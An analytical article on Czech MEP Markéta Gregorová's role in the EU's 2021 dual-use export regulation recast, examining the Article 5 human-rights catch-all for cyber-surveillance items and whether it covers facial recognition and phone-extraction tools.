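# Markéta Gregorová and the EU's 2021 export controls on cyber-surveillance technology

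## The EU's export rules and Gregorová's part in rewriting them

Markéta Gregorová is a Czech Pirate Party politician who has been a member of the European Parliament since 2019. She sits with the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of mostly green and regionalist parties. The European Parliament's *Markéta Gregorová* page listed her in spring 2026 as a member of the trade committee and a vice-chair of the delegation for relations with China. In the second half of 2020 she was the Parliament's rapporteur for a new regulation on exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology that can serve both civilian and military purposes. A rapporteur steers a bill through the Parliament and negotiates on its behalf. The bill became Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which replaced a 2009 regulation, a process EU lawyers call a recast.

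Much of the recast is ordinary trade administration. The dispute that delayed it most was over a small class of products, the tools governments use to spy on people through their phones and computer networks.

### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

The dual-use regulation binds every member state directly, but national authorities decide on export licences. A company that wants to sell a controlled item outside the EU applies to the licensing authority of the country where it is established, and no EU body rules on the application.

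Whether a product needs a licence depends first on whether it is on the control list, Annex I of the regulation. The list had about 1,841 entries in 2017, according to Commission figures reproduced by Parltrack, a website that follows EU bills. The EU takes these entries from lists that its members have agreed with other countries in international export control groups. The main group for surveillance technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on a common list by consensus, without a binding treaty. National authorities rarely refuse licences. In 2016 they issued about 25,000 licences for individual exports and refused about 690, and the refusals amounted to 1.1 per cent of the value of controlled dual-use exports.

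An item that is not on the list can normally leave the EU without a licence. The exceptions are catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of what the buyer is likely to do with it. *Developments in the European Union's dual-use and arms trade controls*, by Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta, describes the three catch-all controls in the 2009 regulation. They covered unlisted items that might contribute to a programme for weapons of mass destruction, had a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or would become parts of illegally exported military equipment.

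An interior ministry might, for example, have wanted a program for sorting intercepted phone traffic to find out who had organised a demonstration. If the program was on no list, the exporter did not need permission to sell it, because none of the three controls applied. The sale had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction or smuggled arms, and a police force is not ordinarily a military user.

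The old rules required authorities to consider human rights only when they assessed a licence application. They then had to take into account the EU's criteria for arms exports, which include the risk of internal repression. The criteria did not apply to items that needed no licence. A government could add national controls on such items, as Germany did in 2015 for monitoring centres (the systems on which police or intelligence officers collect and read intercepted communications) and data retention systems, but other member states did not have to do the same.

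### Why surveillance tools became an issue

The gap became a political issue after the Arab Spring of 2011, when reporters and campaigners traced surveillance equipment in the Middle East and North Africa to its suppliers. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament agrees stricter rules for dual-use technology exports* (2018) lists Libya, Egypt and Bahrain among the destinations for European technology.

Two European companies became symbols of the trade. Hacking Team, of Milan, sold software for taking over phones and computers remotely, and internal files that a hacker published in 2015 showed that its customers included Sudan and Ethiopia. FinFisher, of Munich, made similar software. In *EU to restrict sale of cyber-surveillance goods to repressive regimes*, a report for the news site Euractiv, Stolton (2020) recalls the 2018 news that FinFisher had been supplying the Turkish government without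 a permit. In 2017, the spyware had reportedly been hidden in smartphone apps aimed at opposition protesters and gave access to all the personal data on the phone.

Both cases helped the campaign for new rules, though neither clearly shows the gap in the list. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list in 2013, and the EU list followed, so if FinFisher later sold to Turkey without a permit, the problem was enforcement. The Italian case looks more like leniency. Tiziana Beghin, an Italian member, told the plenary in March 2021 that an Italian company, which she did not name, had been able to export such tools legally because the government of the day chose to overlook the sales, helped by a loophole in European law. Her speech is in the record of the debate, the European Parliament's *Kontrol med udførsel, overførsel, mæglervirksomhed, teknisk assistance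 og transit* (2021).

The better argument for going beyond the list was that it was slow to change. Bromley and colleagues count five kinds of surveillance technology that the Wassenaar states added in eight years: equipment for intercepting mobile phones in 2012, intrusion software and systems for watching internet traffic in 2013, and monitoring centres and digital forensics only in 2019. By then, Germany had controlled monitoring centres for four years. Gregorová told the European Parliament that the arrangement was "hopelessly behind the current technological frontier".

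### Four years of negotiation

In 2014, under pressure from the Parliament, the EU institutions promised to consider using the dual-use regulation against the surveillance trade. On 28 September 2016, the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that the EU keep its own list of surveillance items, beginning with monitoring centres and data retention systems, and add a catch-all control for unlisted items that a buyer might use to violate human rights.

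A bill of this kind needs the consent of both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Parliament's rapporteur at that stage was Klaus Buchner, a German member of the Greens/EFA group from the small Ecological Democratic Party. The plenary adopted his report on 17 January 2018 by 571 votes to 29, with 29 abstentions. Its 98 amendments narrowed the new catch-all to surveillance items but added privacy, free speech and freedom of assembly to the rights that would trigger it. They also required governments to publish details of every licence, granted or refused, at least once a quarter.

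The Council took another seventeen months to reach a position because the governments disagreed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes two rival papers from 2018. Eleven states gave qualified support to a separate EU list in January, and nine rejected it in May. Access Now's *EU*, a joint statement with Amnesty International and other campaign groups, names the nine as Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Gregorová's own government therefore opposed the measure she would later negotiate.

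The mandate that the Council settled on 5 June 2019 left out the EU list, the human rights catch-all and the duty of exporters to exercise due diligence, meaning checks on who will use a product and for what. This was partly because member states expected the new obligations to be hard for companies to interpret and for authorities to enforce, especially in areas of human rights law that export controls had never covered. In *EU Dual Use Reform* (2020), German industry argued that companies lack the intelligence about unstable regions that governments have, so the state should give them clear guidance. There was also a disagreement of principle about whether the EU should hold its exporters to a stricter standard than the rest of the world accepts.

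Buchner saw lobbying at work. "Industry has done a good job," he told Daniel Moßbrucker, who quoted him in *EU states unanimously vote against stricter export controls for surveillance equipment*. Moßbrucker followed the reform for Reporters Without Borders, which campaigned for the controls, so his reading of motives calls for some caution. His account of who took which position is harder to dismiss because it rests on leaked German and Council papers.

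Talks could now begin in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a final text. The European elections of May 2019 had come in between, so on 16 October the leaders of the new Parliament confirmed the previous Parliament's mandate as unfinished business. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) lists four trilogues, held on 21 October and 13 November 2019 and on 13 February and 22 September 2020. The negotiators announced a deal on 9 November 2020.

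Both sides had made concessions. The Council accepted a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance items, which became Article 5, and far more public reporting than it had wanted. The Parliament gave up the separate EU list and the wider catalogue of rights, and accepted a narrower definition of surveillance items than either it or the Commission had proposed.

The plenary approved the text on 25 March 2021 by 642 votes to 37, with 9 abstentions. The EU's Official Journal published it on 11 June, and it has applied since 9 September 2021. *Review of dual-use export controls* (Immenkamp, 2017), a Parliament briefing last updated in July 2021, gives the date as 8 September.

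### Germany's reported change of position

Press accounts describe a change in Germany's stance as decisive. According to Stolton, Germany was rumoured in mid-2019 to be holding up the Council's position because of commercial interests. The country accounts for an estimated 50 to 60 per cent of the EU's dual-use exports. Germany became more willing to listen to the Parliament once it held the Council's rotating presidency and chaired the talks, and some people speculated that the FinFisher affair was the cause.

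Croatia held the Council presidency for the first half of 2020, and Germany took over in July, not in January as Stolton writes. The error matters because the turning point in the talks came under Croatia. The Council of the EU's *PRES compromise proposal* (2020) records that, at the trilogue of 13 February, the Parliament and the Council asked the Commission to write a compromise on unlisted items, including surveillance technology.

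Germany's position had been mixed before its presidency. Leaked papers in Moßbrucker's *Surveillance exports* show Sweden and Finland leading the resistance in 2018, although Germany and France had earlier seen "no need" for a human rights catch-all. When the Council agreed its mandate in June 2019, Germany went along but was the only state to attach a declaration, which asked that the talks with the Parliament explore workable surveillance controls. The German position had therefore begun to soften a year before the presidency. FinFisher may have contributed to the change, and so may the national controls of 2015, since an EU regulation would extend to competitors the rules that German exporters already followed. The public evidence does not settle the motive, but the searches of FinFisher's premises in October 2020 cannot have changed Berlin's mind, because the German presidency had already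 circulated a draft containing the new catch-all on 10 July.

### Gregorová's share

Gregorová had led the European Parliament's negotiating team since July 2020, according to *Dual use goods*, the Parliament's press release on the deal. Buchner gave up his seat that month. Three of the four trilogues had already taken place, and she took over his negotiating mandate.

The Council of the EU had also offered the main concession, or very nearly, by the time Gregorová arrived. Its *Recast of Regulation 428/2009* (2020), the German draft of 10 July, contains the surveillance catch-all as Article 4a, along with the procedure for governments to inform one another when they use it. On 22 July the member states' ambassadors approved a revised mandate without debate, and Agence Europe's *Dual-use goods, further revision of EU Council's mandate* observed that a compromise on surveillance at last seemed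 to be emerging.

Comparing the July mandate with the Council's text of 16 October gives some idea of what the talks added while she led the team. The changes are few, and most are in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that guide how a law is read but impose no duties. Under the October text, licensing authorities should consider in particular the risk of internal repression and serious human rights violations when they assess surveillance items. The July mandate's description of risky technology mentioned only intrusion into information and telecommunications systems. The October text adds deep packet inspection, a way of reading data as it passes through a network. It also mentions biometric data, which would matter in the later argument over facial recognition. One change was more permissive, adding "network security" to billing and marketing among the commercial uses that the Council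 regarded as generally harmless.

The Council papers do not record who asked for what, but most of these additions fit the Parliament's aims. They came after the only one of the four trilogues that took place in Gregorová's time. They are modest compared with the catch-all itself.

Gregorová also shared the lead with Bernd Lange, a German Social Democrat who chaired the trade committee. The press release calls her the leader of the negotiating team and him the head of the delegation. Both descriptions are consistent with the Parliament's rules, under which the rapporteur leads the negotiators and the committee chair presides over them. Lange had been involved with the file for longer.

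Colleagues divided the credit in much the same way in the European Parliament debate of March 2021. Maroš Šefčovič, speaking for the Commission, thanked both for their "key role in brokering this agreement". Geert Bourgeois, who had followed the bill for the conservative ECR group, thanked the rapporteur and then called Lange's part very decisive. Gregorová first thanked Buchner, who she said "took up this political battle", then Lange and the members who had followed the bill for the other groups.

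On this record, Gregorová closed a deal whose main terms others had set. She still had a real choice, because the Council's offer fell well short of the mandate she had inherited and she could have advised the Parliament to hold out for more. Manuela Ripa, who had taken over Buchner's seat and spoke for Gregorová's own group in the debate, called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory. She blamed the Council for years of obstruction and the German presidency for forcing through a text full of gaps, and did not mention Gregorová.

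## Human rights as a ground for stopping an export

Gregorová made her general case for the controls on 25 March 2021, in the speech that opened the plenary debate on the deal. Her argument rests on four premises, some much better supported than others.

### The case for controls

Gregorová started from the claim that European surveillance tools reach dictatorships, which use them for repression. She told the European Parliament that the Chinese Communist Party silenced its opponents with technology it had "legally bought, or backwards-engineered, from our companies". The Commission's 2016 proposal had made the same general point, citing "numerous reports" of exports to repressive regimes and conflict areas. Governments had used the tools to break into the computers of dissidents and human rights activists, some of whom were imprisoned or died. The Hacking Team and FinFisher cases fit this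 description. In the plenary debate, the Dutch liberal Liesje Schreinemacher cited a report that three European companies had sold surveillance technology, including facial recognition, to China. That report supports the claim that the technology was "legally bought", but nobody in the debate offered evidence of reverse engineering.

Gregorová also argued that control would cost little. The negotiators had confined the new controls to a tiny share of exports, and surveillance technology was "not the big job-creator in the EU". The Commission had reached a similar view in 2016, when it expected its version to affect only "a very small trade volume" and to need about one extra full-time post. These are estimates, as the Commission acknowledged that there were no official statistics on dual-use trade, and many of the companies and organisations it consulted worried about the economic effects.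 No opponent in the debate offered a figure to counter them, though. But the expected cost was low because the controls cover few products, and Manuela Ripa complained that most surveillance systems escape them.

Gregorová's next premise was that the Wassenaar Arrangement moves too slowly, so the EU needs a listing power of its own. The record supports her complaint, and the arrangement has not obviously become faster since. In October 2024 SIPRI thought political divisions among the members made it unlikely that they would soon agree to list tools that trick phone networks into revealing a user's location. Her remedy is less convincing. She credited the recast with "new listing mechanisms", but the Parliament had given up the separate EU list. The remaining procedure allows a shared licence requirement to be published once all 27 member states agree, so it still requires unanimity, though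 among fewer states than Wassenaar's 42.

Gregorová accepted that the EU could not stop the spread of these tools alone and wanted democracies to build joint controls. Her model was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. She urged the member states to use the new articles against China, which had just imposed sanctions on five members of the Parliament.

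The Cold War comparison fits the call for allies better than it fits the law. The Cold War committee treated a bloc of states as adversaries, while the recast's human-rights control depends on what a given buyer will do with a given product. China also appears in the speech as both a buyer of European tools and one of the busiest suppliers of such tools to other dictatorships. Joint controls among democracies might limit what China can buy, but they would not stop it from selling to those governments.

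### Lost sales, other suppliers and double standards

Gunnar Beck, a German member who spoke for the nationalist ID group, agreed that nobody should help authoritarian regimes suppress their opponents. But he said Europe already depended on American and Chinese surveillance technology and would be "shooting itself in the foot" if it gave up export opportunities. He also doubted that the rest of the world would follow.

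The argument about lost sales seems inconsistent with the size of the trade. If the controls affect few exports, they cannot do much to hold European technology back, and Beck gave no figures showing a larger effect.

His doubt about other countries is more serious. The Commission conceded in 2016 that it could not be sure other major suppliers would adopt similar controls. Gregorová's remark about Chinese suppliers strengthens the doubt, because a police force that cannot buy from a European company may buy from a Chinese one instead.

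How much this matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If they are meant to reduce repression, a rule that only sends the buyer to another supplier achieves little, unless the European product is better or the delay hinders the buyer. If they are meant to keep European companies from taking part, the rule can succeed whatever competitors do. Gregorová called the trade "immoral and damaging", and only the claim that it is damaging depends on what suppliers elsewhere do.

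Clare Daly, an Irish member of the Left group, welcomed the text but accused her colleagues of double standards. She said they criticised China and Russia while the EU armed Israel and exported to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were at war in Yemen. She asked what reason there was to welcome this rule if human rights did not stop arms sales. Filip De Man, a Belgian member of Beck's group, made a similar complaint about arms for Saudi Arabia.

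Inconsistency over arms does not justify leaving surveillance tools uncontrolled. Daly's charge is stronger as a prediction that authorities will be strict with rivals and lenient with good customers. Gregorová did little to counter that prediction, since China was the only present-day destination she named, while Bernd Lange named Myanmar, Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

Industry raised a different objection, that export controls were the wrong instrument. Orgalime, an association of European engineering industries, argued in its comments on the Commission's proposal that the controls exist to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to protect national security, and should remain "true to this aim". But the old rules already left some room for human rights in national controls and licensing decisions. The main change was an EU-wide control that gave exporters a part in detecting likely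 abuse.

### Four versions of the human-rights test

The institutions had to settle how much an authority or exporter must know before a sale needs a licence, and their texts differed considerably on this.

| Text | Use that triggers the control | What must connect the sale to that use |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2016 | Use of any unlisted dual-use item by people responsible for, or complicit in, serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | A competent body has identified the violations, and there is evidence that the buyer used this or a similar item to commit them |
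| Parliament, 2018 | Use of a surveillance item in connection with violations of human rights or humanitarian law | A competent body has identified serious violations in the country, and there is reason to suspect that the buyer may use the item for violations |
| Council, 2019 | No human-rights catch-all | None |
| Final law, 2021 | Use of a surveillance item in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law | The authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for such a use, or the exporter is aware that it is |

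The Commission's test for stopping an export was the hardest to meet. It required evidence of how the buyer had used similar products, so a sale to a police force buying its first surveillance system might well have gone ahead.

The Parliament lowered the required standard from "evidence" to "reason to suspect". Under its amendments, which the Council of the EU circulated in January 2018, the violation the buyer might commit no longer had to be serious, as long as a competent body had found serious violations in the country. Members put the rights they had added, such as privacy, into the definition of surveillance items. They also deleted a reference to companies' freedom to conduct business from the closing recital.

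In the recitals of its 2019 mandate, the Council of the EU called it "appropriate to control" unlisted items, including surveillance items, that people responsible for serious human-rights violations might misuse. But the governments left out the catch-all provision that would have controlled such items. In *EU-Dual-Use Regulation*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed the compromise because member states had committed themselves to their human-rights obligations. That commitment applied to governments and required little of exporters.

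The final test is in one respect easier to meet than the Commission's or the Parliament's. No international or national body needs to have found violations beforehand, and a licensing authority can intervene when an item "may be intended" for abuse. But the control covers only surveillance items, narrowly defined, and the final text drops the list of named rights.

The removal of privacy from that list matters most, because an unlawful wiretap violates privacy whatever happens next. Under the Parliament's wording, the risk of such a wiretap might have been enough to stop an export. Under the final law, someone has to connect the wiretap with internal repression or with a violation that counts as serious. The EU's arms export criteria define internal repression to include torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major violations of internationally recognised rights. Mass interception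 could count as one of these other major violations, but an exporter could reasonably be unsure.

The European Parliament's *Control of exports, brokering, technical assistance, transit and transfer of dual-use items* (2021), a summary of the adopted text, gives the test as "serious and systematic violations", which makes it look stricter than it is. Article 5, as SIPRI quotes it, does not include the word "systematic", so the violations need not form a pattern.

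### How Article 5 works

Under Article 5, the licensing authority can inform an exporter that an unlisted surveillance item is or may be intended, wholly or partly, for one of the prohibited uses. Once informed, the exporter needs a licence, regardless of what it believes about the buyer.

The process can also start with the exporter, which must notify the authority if it is "aware, according to its due diligence findings", that the item is intended for a prohibited use. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.

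The authority can therefore act when misuse is only possible, while the exporter's duty begins with awareness. In guidelines published in October 2024, quoted by SIPRI, the Commission explained that awareness means "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", and that the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. The Commission also expects exporters to seek the information they need to judge the risk, and to assess each sale on its own facts. This applies to makers of components as well as finished systems.

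Under Article 5(3), a member state may pass a stricter national law that requires a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting a prohibited use. The 2009 regulation had a similar option for its catch-all on weapons of mass destruction. Because each member state chooses whether to pass such a law, an exporter's duties can depend on the country where it is established.

A state that imposes a licence requirement under Article 5 informs its customs service. Unless the case is too sensitive, it also informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 30 working days to review the information. If all of them agree that essentially identical transactions should need a licence, the Commission publishes the item and, where appropriate, the destination in the Official Journal. Bromley and colleagues add that the states must "consider" supporting the item's inclusion in the appropriate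 international control list.

The Commission's 2016 draft would have made common action easier. When one state imposed a licence requirement, the others would have had ten working days to object, and if none did, all of them would have had to require licences for similar transactions. But an objection would have forced the first state to withdraw its requirement unless it invoked essential security interests. Under the final law, that state can keep its requirement, but the others are not bound by it just because they did not object, so a company in a neighbouring country may still be free to make the sale. Marietje Schaake, the Dutch liberal who drafted the foreign affairs committee's opinion on the bill, had wanted to end what she called "license shopping", according to the Council of the EU's note on the 2018 debate.

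### National controls and the licensing decision

Article 9 lets a member state prohibit the export of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights. The item does not have to meet the narrow definition, and the state does not need the agreement of others. Spain and Germany both have data retention systems on their national lists, according to SIPRI.

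Member states had this power before the recast, but Article 10 now lets one state act on another's national control list. The Commission publishes the lists, and a state can require a licence for a particular export of an item on another state's list. It must first judge that the item may serve a use of concern and inform the exporter. Bromley and colleagues point out that this mechanism does not require exporters to report what they know about the buyer. Ripa told the European Parliament that the remaining hope lay in stricter national laws.

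When a sale requires a licence, the authority must still decide whether to allow it. Under Article 15, it must "take into account" all relevant considerations, including international obligations, sanctions, the intended end use and the risk that the item will end up with someone else. It must also consider national foreign and security policy, including the arms export criteria and their test of internal repression.

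Bromley and colleagues conclude that authorities must refuse a licence if the buyer might use the item for internal repression. That is a strong reading of "take into account", which ordinarily allows authorities to weigh one consideration against another. Campaign groups had hoped for firmer wording. In Amnesty International's *European Parliament must vote to stop surveillance equipment going to rights-abusing governments* (2018), they expected the Parliament's text to oblige states to refuse exports likely to lead to serious violations, and authorities to examine surveillance law in the buyer's country. Article 15 does not spell out either duty.

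The arms criteria are also an imperfect guide because governments wrote them for military equipment. SIPRI notes that they do not address how a buyer has used surveillance tools, which is what an authority would most want to know.

### A police buyer with a bad record

Suppose a company wants to sell a program for sorting intercepted phone traffic to a foreign police force that has repeatedly jailed demonstrators without charge. The program is not on any list, but it meets the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, and the authority has not contacted the company.

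If a police official writes that the force needs the program to find and detain the organisers of a strike, the company knows enough that it must notify its licensing authority. If the authority requires a licence, the company has to apply for one, normally with a statement from the buyer about the intended use. The authority then weighs the application under Article 15. It has strong grounds to refuse, though the article does not explicitly require it to.

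Now suppose the company has only read about the arrests, and nothing connects the program with them. The buyer's record is a warning sign, and the guidelines refer exporters to material that treats both past and current conduct as relevant. But as the Commission reads Article 5(2), suspicion is not awareness, so the company does not have to notify anyone. In a member state that has used the option in Article 5(3), the same suspicion may mean it needs a licence. Elsewhere it can ask the authority for advice, but a hesitant company has a commercial reason not to, because the authority may respond by requiring a licence, for which possible misuse is enough.

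The hardest case is a company that makes no checks, because Article 5(2) ties awareness to due diligence findings and such a company has none. Gregorová and Lange both told the plenary that the recast imposed due diligence on companies, but Bromley and colleagues found no explicit legal obligation in the agreed text to have due diligence measures. The Commission's 2016 draft had referred to the exporter's "obligation to exercise due diligence", and the negotiators dropped the word "obligation".

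Campaign groups saw this kind of softening as the reform's main failure. In a joint statement in March 2021, Reporters Without Borders (2021) and its partners accused member states and industry groups of resisting "strong, binding commitments" for companies and authorities. Amnesty International called the deal a "missed opportunity".

Daly saw a related weakness in the test. She told the European Parliament that she found it hard to imagine anybody admitting that a product was for repression, although she had no doubt that many were. A police force will say that it is fighting crime, and the seller has little reason to question this. Her objection applies less to the authority's own power to intervene, because an official can act on intelligence, a warning from another member state or a newspaper report. But the authority must first hear of the sale, and a company does not ordinarily have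 to report the sale of an unlisted product.

BAFA, the German licensing authority, replies that wilful ignorance is no defence. This reading is sensible and fits the Commission's view that exporters must take steps to inform themselves. It helps most when the warning signs are obvious and someone can show that the company chose to ignore them. A company that was merely careless, or that asked and accepted a bland answer, would be harder to pursue. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter either, because they are a non-binding recommendation.

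The guidelines also came late, three years after the recast began to apply. The Commission had promised in 2016 to try to have them ready at about the time the law entered into force, and Gregorová asked in her speech for them to arrive on time. SIPRI reports that businesses and others who commented on the 2023 draft had asked for practical examples and case studies. The Commission included no case studies in the final version.

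## Which surveillance tools are covered, and whether facial recognition is

Gregorová's boldest claims for the recast concerned facial recognition. In the European Parliament's announcement of the deal in November 2020, she said that the EU "will control the export of biometric surveillance", which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. She went further in March 2021, saying in the European Parliament's *Parliament agrees to new EU export rules on dual use items* that the new rules would "make sure that our facial recognition technology" did not end up with the Chinese Communist Party or other authoritarian regimes. She was more cautious in her group's press release of the same day, Greens/EFA's *New rules make export of surveillance technology more difficult* (2021), saying that such regimes could "no longer easily import" it.

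Article 5 applies only to items that meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. A company that sells anything else has no duty to notify under it, even if the company knows that the buyer is planning repression.

### European sales to China

The sales that worried Gregorová had already taken place. Amnesty International's *EU companies selling surveillance tools to China's human rights abusers*, published in September 2020 shortly before the last trilogue, names three companies. The French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition equipment to the Shanghai police. The Swedish company Axis Communications stated on its website that it had expanded a camera network in the southern city of Guilin from 8,000 to 30,000 cameras as part of a state surveillance programme called Skynet. The Dutch company Noldus Information Technology sold software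 that reads emotions from faces, and Amnesty found that China's Ministry of Public Security used it. It also supplied at least two universities in Xinjiang, where the authorities have held an estimated one million Uyghurs and other people in camps.

The Morpho contract is closest to what Gregorová described, since a police force bought facial recognition directly. Amnesty warned of a risk that the authorities would use the European products against Uyghurs, but that warning does not prove that they did.

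Axis told Amnesty that it did not need a licence to export cameras for Chinese mass surveillance programmes. Amnesty replied that this was "exactly the problem". A fair test of the recast is whether these companies would need a licence for the same sales today.

### What happened to biometric data

Article 2(20) defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons by monitoring, extracting ...". The definition does not mention biometrics.

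Early reports of the deal gave a different impression. Biometric Update's *Informal agreement on restricting exports of biometric surveillance technology reached by EU* announced limits on facial recognition exports. Stolton quoted wording that covered surveillance using data, "including biometrics data", but added that member states would decide whether the restrictions included facial recognition.

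The words he quoted are in recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The recital describes the risks behind the new catch-all. They arise "in particular" when a tool breaks into a system, or inspects the traffic passing through it, and takes data, such as biometric data, "from those systems" for covert surveillance. A program that secretly copies the photographs in an identity-card database fits this description well, but software that picks out a face in a crowd does not. The phrase "in particular" leaves room for other cases, although a recital can only help interpret the definition.

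A leaked draft of the Commission's 2016 proposal named biometrics as an example of surveillance technology, but the Commission removed the mention before publication, as van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues found in *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (2021). The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned their study from the University of Amsterdam, and they interviewed both Gregorová's policy adviser and the founder of Noldus.

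### The conditions in the definition

A cyber-surveillance item must first be dual-use, which probably excludes little. During the talks, the Council argued that surveillance items were already dual-use.

The words "specially designed" exclude much more. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission issued that October, require covert surveillance to have been "the main purpose of the development and design of the product", though the product may have other uses. The preceding sentence in the guidelines requires only that the technical features be suitable for covert surveillance and "objectively enable" it. The guidelines present the stricter test as following from the looser one, but it does not, because many products could enable covert surveillance without being made mainly for it.

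Van Daalen and colleagues had proposed a test closer to the looser one, based on the Wassenaar Arrangement's drafting rules from 1996, under which a specially designed object has "particular features to achieve some particular purpose". Marketing material can serve as evidence of that purpose, and the guidelines treat advertising for covert surveillance as a warning sign. Sellers therefore have some influence over the outcome, since they write the advertisements.

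The Council of the European Union considers surveillance covert when a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance" and so cannot avoid it or behave differently. Surveillance by equipment in a public place can be covert if someone uses the data for purposes unknown to the people being watched. Van Daalen and colleagues preferred a broader reading, because governments can also violate the rights of people who know in general terms that someone is watching. They considered surveillance covert if a person does not know whether and how someone is using information to target her specifically.

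The surveillance must also be of living people, and the data must come from an information or telecommunication system. A laser microphone, which picks up conversations from a distance, is covert and on the control list, but it is not a cyber-surveillance item because it takes sound from a room rather than from such a system. A product needs only one of the four functions in the definition, however, so a program that analyses data collected by other equipment can qualify.

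### Why the negotiators kept it narrow

Companies would have to judge for themselves whether their products met the definition, so industry wanted it to be precise. According to van Daalen and colleagues, the technology trade association Digital Europe warned in 2017 that a vague definition might delay exports of legitimate and essential products.

SIPRI explains that governments have also been unwilling to control surveillance tools with real civilian uses because they fear disrupting the trade in cybersecurity products. A vulnerability scanner, for example, finds weak points in a network, which the person running it may want to repair or exploit.

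Gregorová presented the narrow scope as a merit and told the European Parliament that the negotiators had "carefully listened to our businesses". This is hard to reconcile with her promise on facial recognition, because European companies dominated the biometric surveillance industry, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty also reported that most EU governments, including those of France and Sweden, were resisting stronger safeguards for this technology. Morpho was French and Axis is Swedish, which suggests that the two governments had a commercial motive but does not prove it.

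The concern about legitimate products applies to facial recognition as well as cybersecurity. In a proposal for American export rules, which Biometric Update reported alongside the EU deal, Microsoft pointed out that the same technology can be used to find a missing child or a dissident. But a wider definition would not by itself have stopped harmless sales, because the controls in Article 5 also depend on what the buyer intends to do. The main drawback would have been that more companies had to check their customers.

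### Spyware and billing software

Phone spyware is the easiest case. It meets every condition of the definition because it secretly enters a device and extracts data about the user. But the definition adds little for spyware, since the control list already covers the tools for creating, delivering and controlling it.

Manuela Ripa told the European Parliament that some telephone billing technology could also record conversations, and that companies could export it without difficulty. Recital 8 leaves a little room to control such sales because it describes only items "used for purely commercial applications" as generally harmless, and a security service that wants to intercept calls is not using the software commercially. But the guidelines exclude billing products from the definition because these products are not specially designed for covert surveillance.

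Ripa was therefore right about this gap, at least for a genuine billing system. If the seller had rebuilt the software for interception, the new version's main purpose might well be covert surveillance.

### Faces on camera

Visible street cameras are themselves outside the definition, according to the Council of the European Union, because they film a public space and do not collect data from a system. Article 5 would therefore not apply to the cameras that Axis supplied to Guilin, even if the police wanted to run facial recognition on them.

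Recognition software may change whether a camera system is covered. According to the guidelines, an entire system of cameras and artificial intelligence "could potentially" be a cyber-surveillance item. SIPRI doubts that a system could meet the test of covert surveillance if its footage comes from cameras that everyone can see. But a woman who notices a camera may expect to be filmed without knowing that software is comparing her face with a list of government critics. Under the guidelines, such an undisclosed use of data can make surveillance covert.

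The reply is weaker when a government is open about its surveillance. People in a city with a well-known facial recognition network can expect the police to identify them, so the surveillance is arguably not covert. A test based on expectations may therefore protect people least where surveillance is most pervasive.

Software that searches stored footage is more likely to qualify. The archive is an information system, and the people recorded in it cannot know when an officer later searches for their faces. The guidelines state that facial and emotion recognition for analysing stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition. They add that exporters must examine carefully whether the software is specially designed for covert surveillance, since facial recognition has other uses, such as confirming a person's identity.

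A program made to trace people through police video archives might pass that test, but a general recognition engine, which a bank or a border agency could also buy, would probably fail. The same distinction could determine whether the controls cover a sale like Morpho's, since the company specialised in both identity systems and security.

Van Daalen and colleagues noted in 2021 that recognition software specially designed for cameras would arguably escape the definition, while software that could also search images from the internet would not. They suggested that policymakers look into this gap. The guidelines have narrowed it by mentioning stored images and whole systems, but they do not make clear whether live video from a street camera counts as data from a system.

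### Tools for unlocking phones

Police use phone-extraction tools to copy the contents of a device in their possession. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes tools that can bypass passcodes and encryption to copy messages, photographs and location records. Van Daalen and colleagues thought such tools met the definition, because the phone's owner does not know in advance whether and how someone will use her data to target her.

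Sweden's licensing authority, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, disagrees. It told Human Rights Watch, for the study of EU surveillance exports *Looking the Other Way* (2026), that such tools may fall outside the controls. It cited a passage in the guidelines that excludes forensic tools not specially designed for covert surveillance. This reading makes some sense, since police often seize a phone openly and the owner can guess that they will search it. But police may also copy a phone while its owner is in custody, and the owner may never learn what they took.

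Human Rights Watch calls the exception a loophole that leaves such technology outside the regulation. This claim goes further than the passage, which concerns only the definition. The control list separately covers tools that bypass a phone's authentication to extract raw data, with some exceptions. A listed tool needs a licence whether or not the surveillance is covert.

The definition still matters for listed tools because the EU reports separately on exports of cyber-surveillance items. Human Rights Watch found in commercial trade data that MSAB had exported extraction tools to India every year from 2023, though it found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products. Sweden reported to the Commission that it had no applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2023, although the authority said it omits some information for secrecy. If the Swedish reading is correct,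 the public figures on surveillance exports can leave out a tool that opens locked phones.

### Lange's reading and Ripa's

Bernd Lange told the plenary in March 2021 that the negotiators had made sure the controls would cover modern technologies such as facial and emotion recognition. Ripa took nearly the opposite view, objecting above all to the word "covert" because most surveillance systems, such as cameras, operate in plain sight. This was one of her main reasons for calling the law a Pyrrhic victory.

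Lange could cite the mention of biometric data in recital 8, and the guidelines on stored video later gave his reading some support, though neither makes it certain that facial recognition is covered. SIPRI lists facial recognition among the tools the catch-all might cover, but says it is unclear whether and how the definition would capture them.

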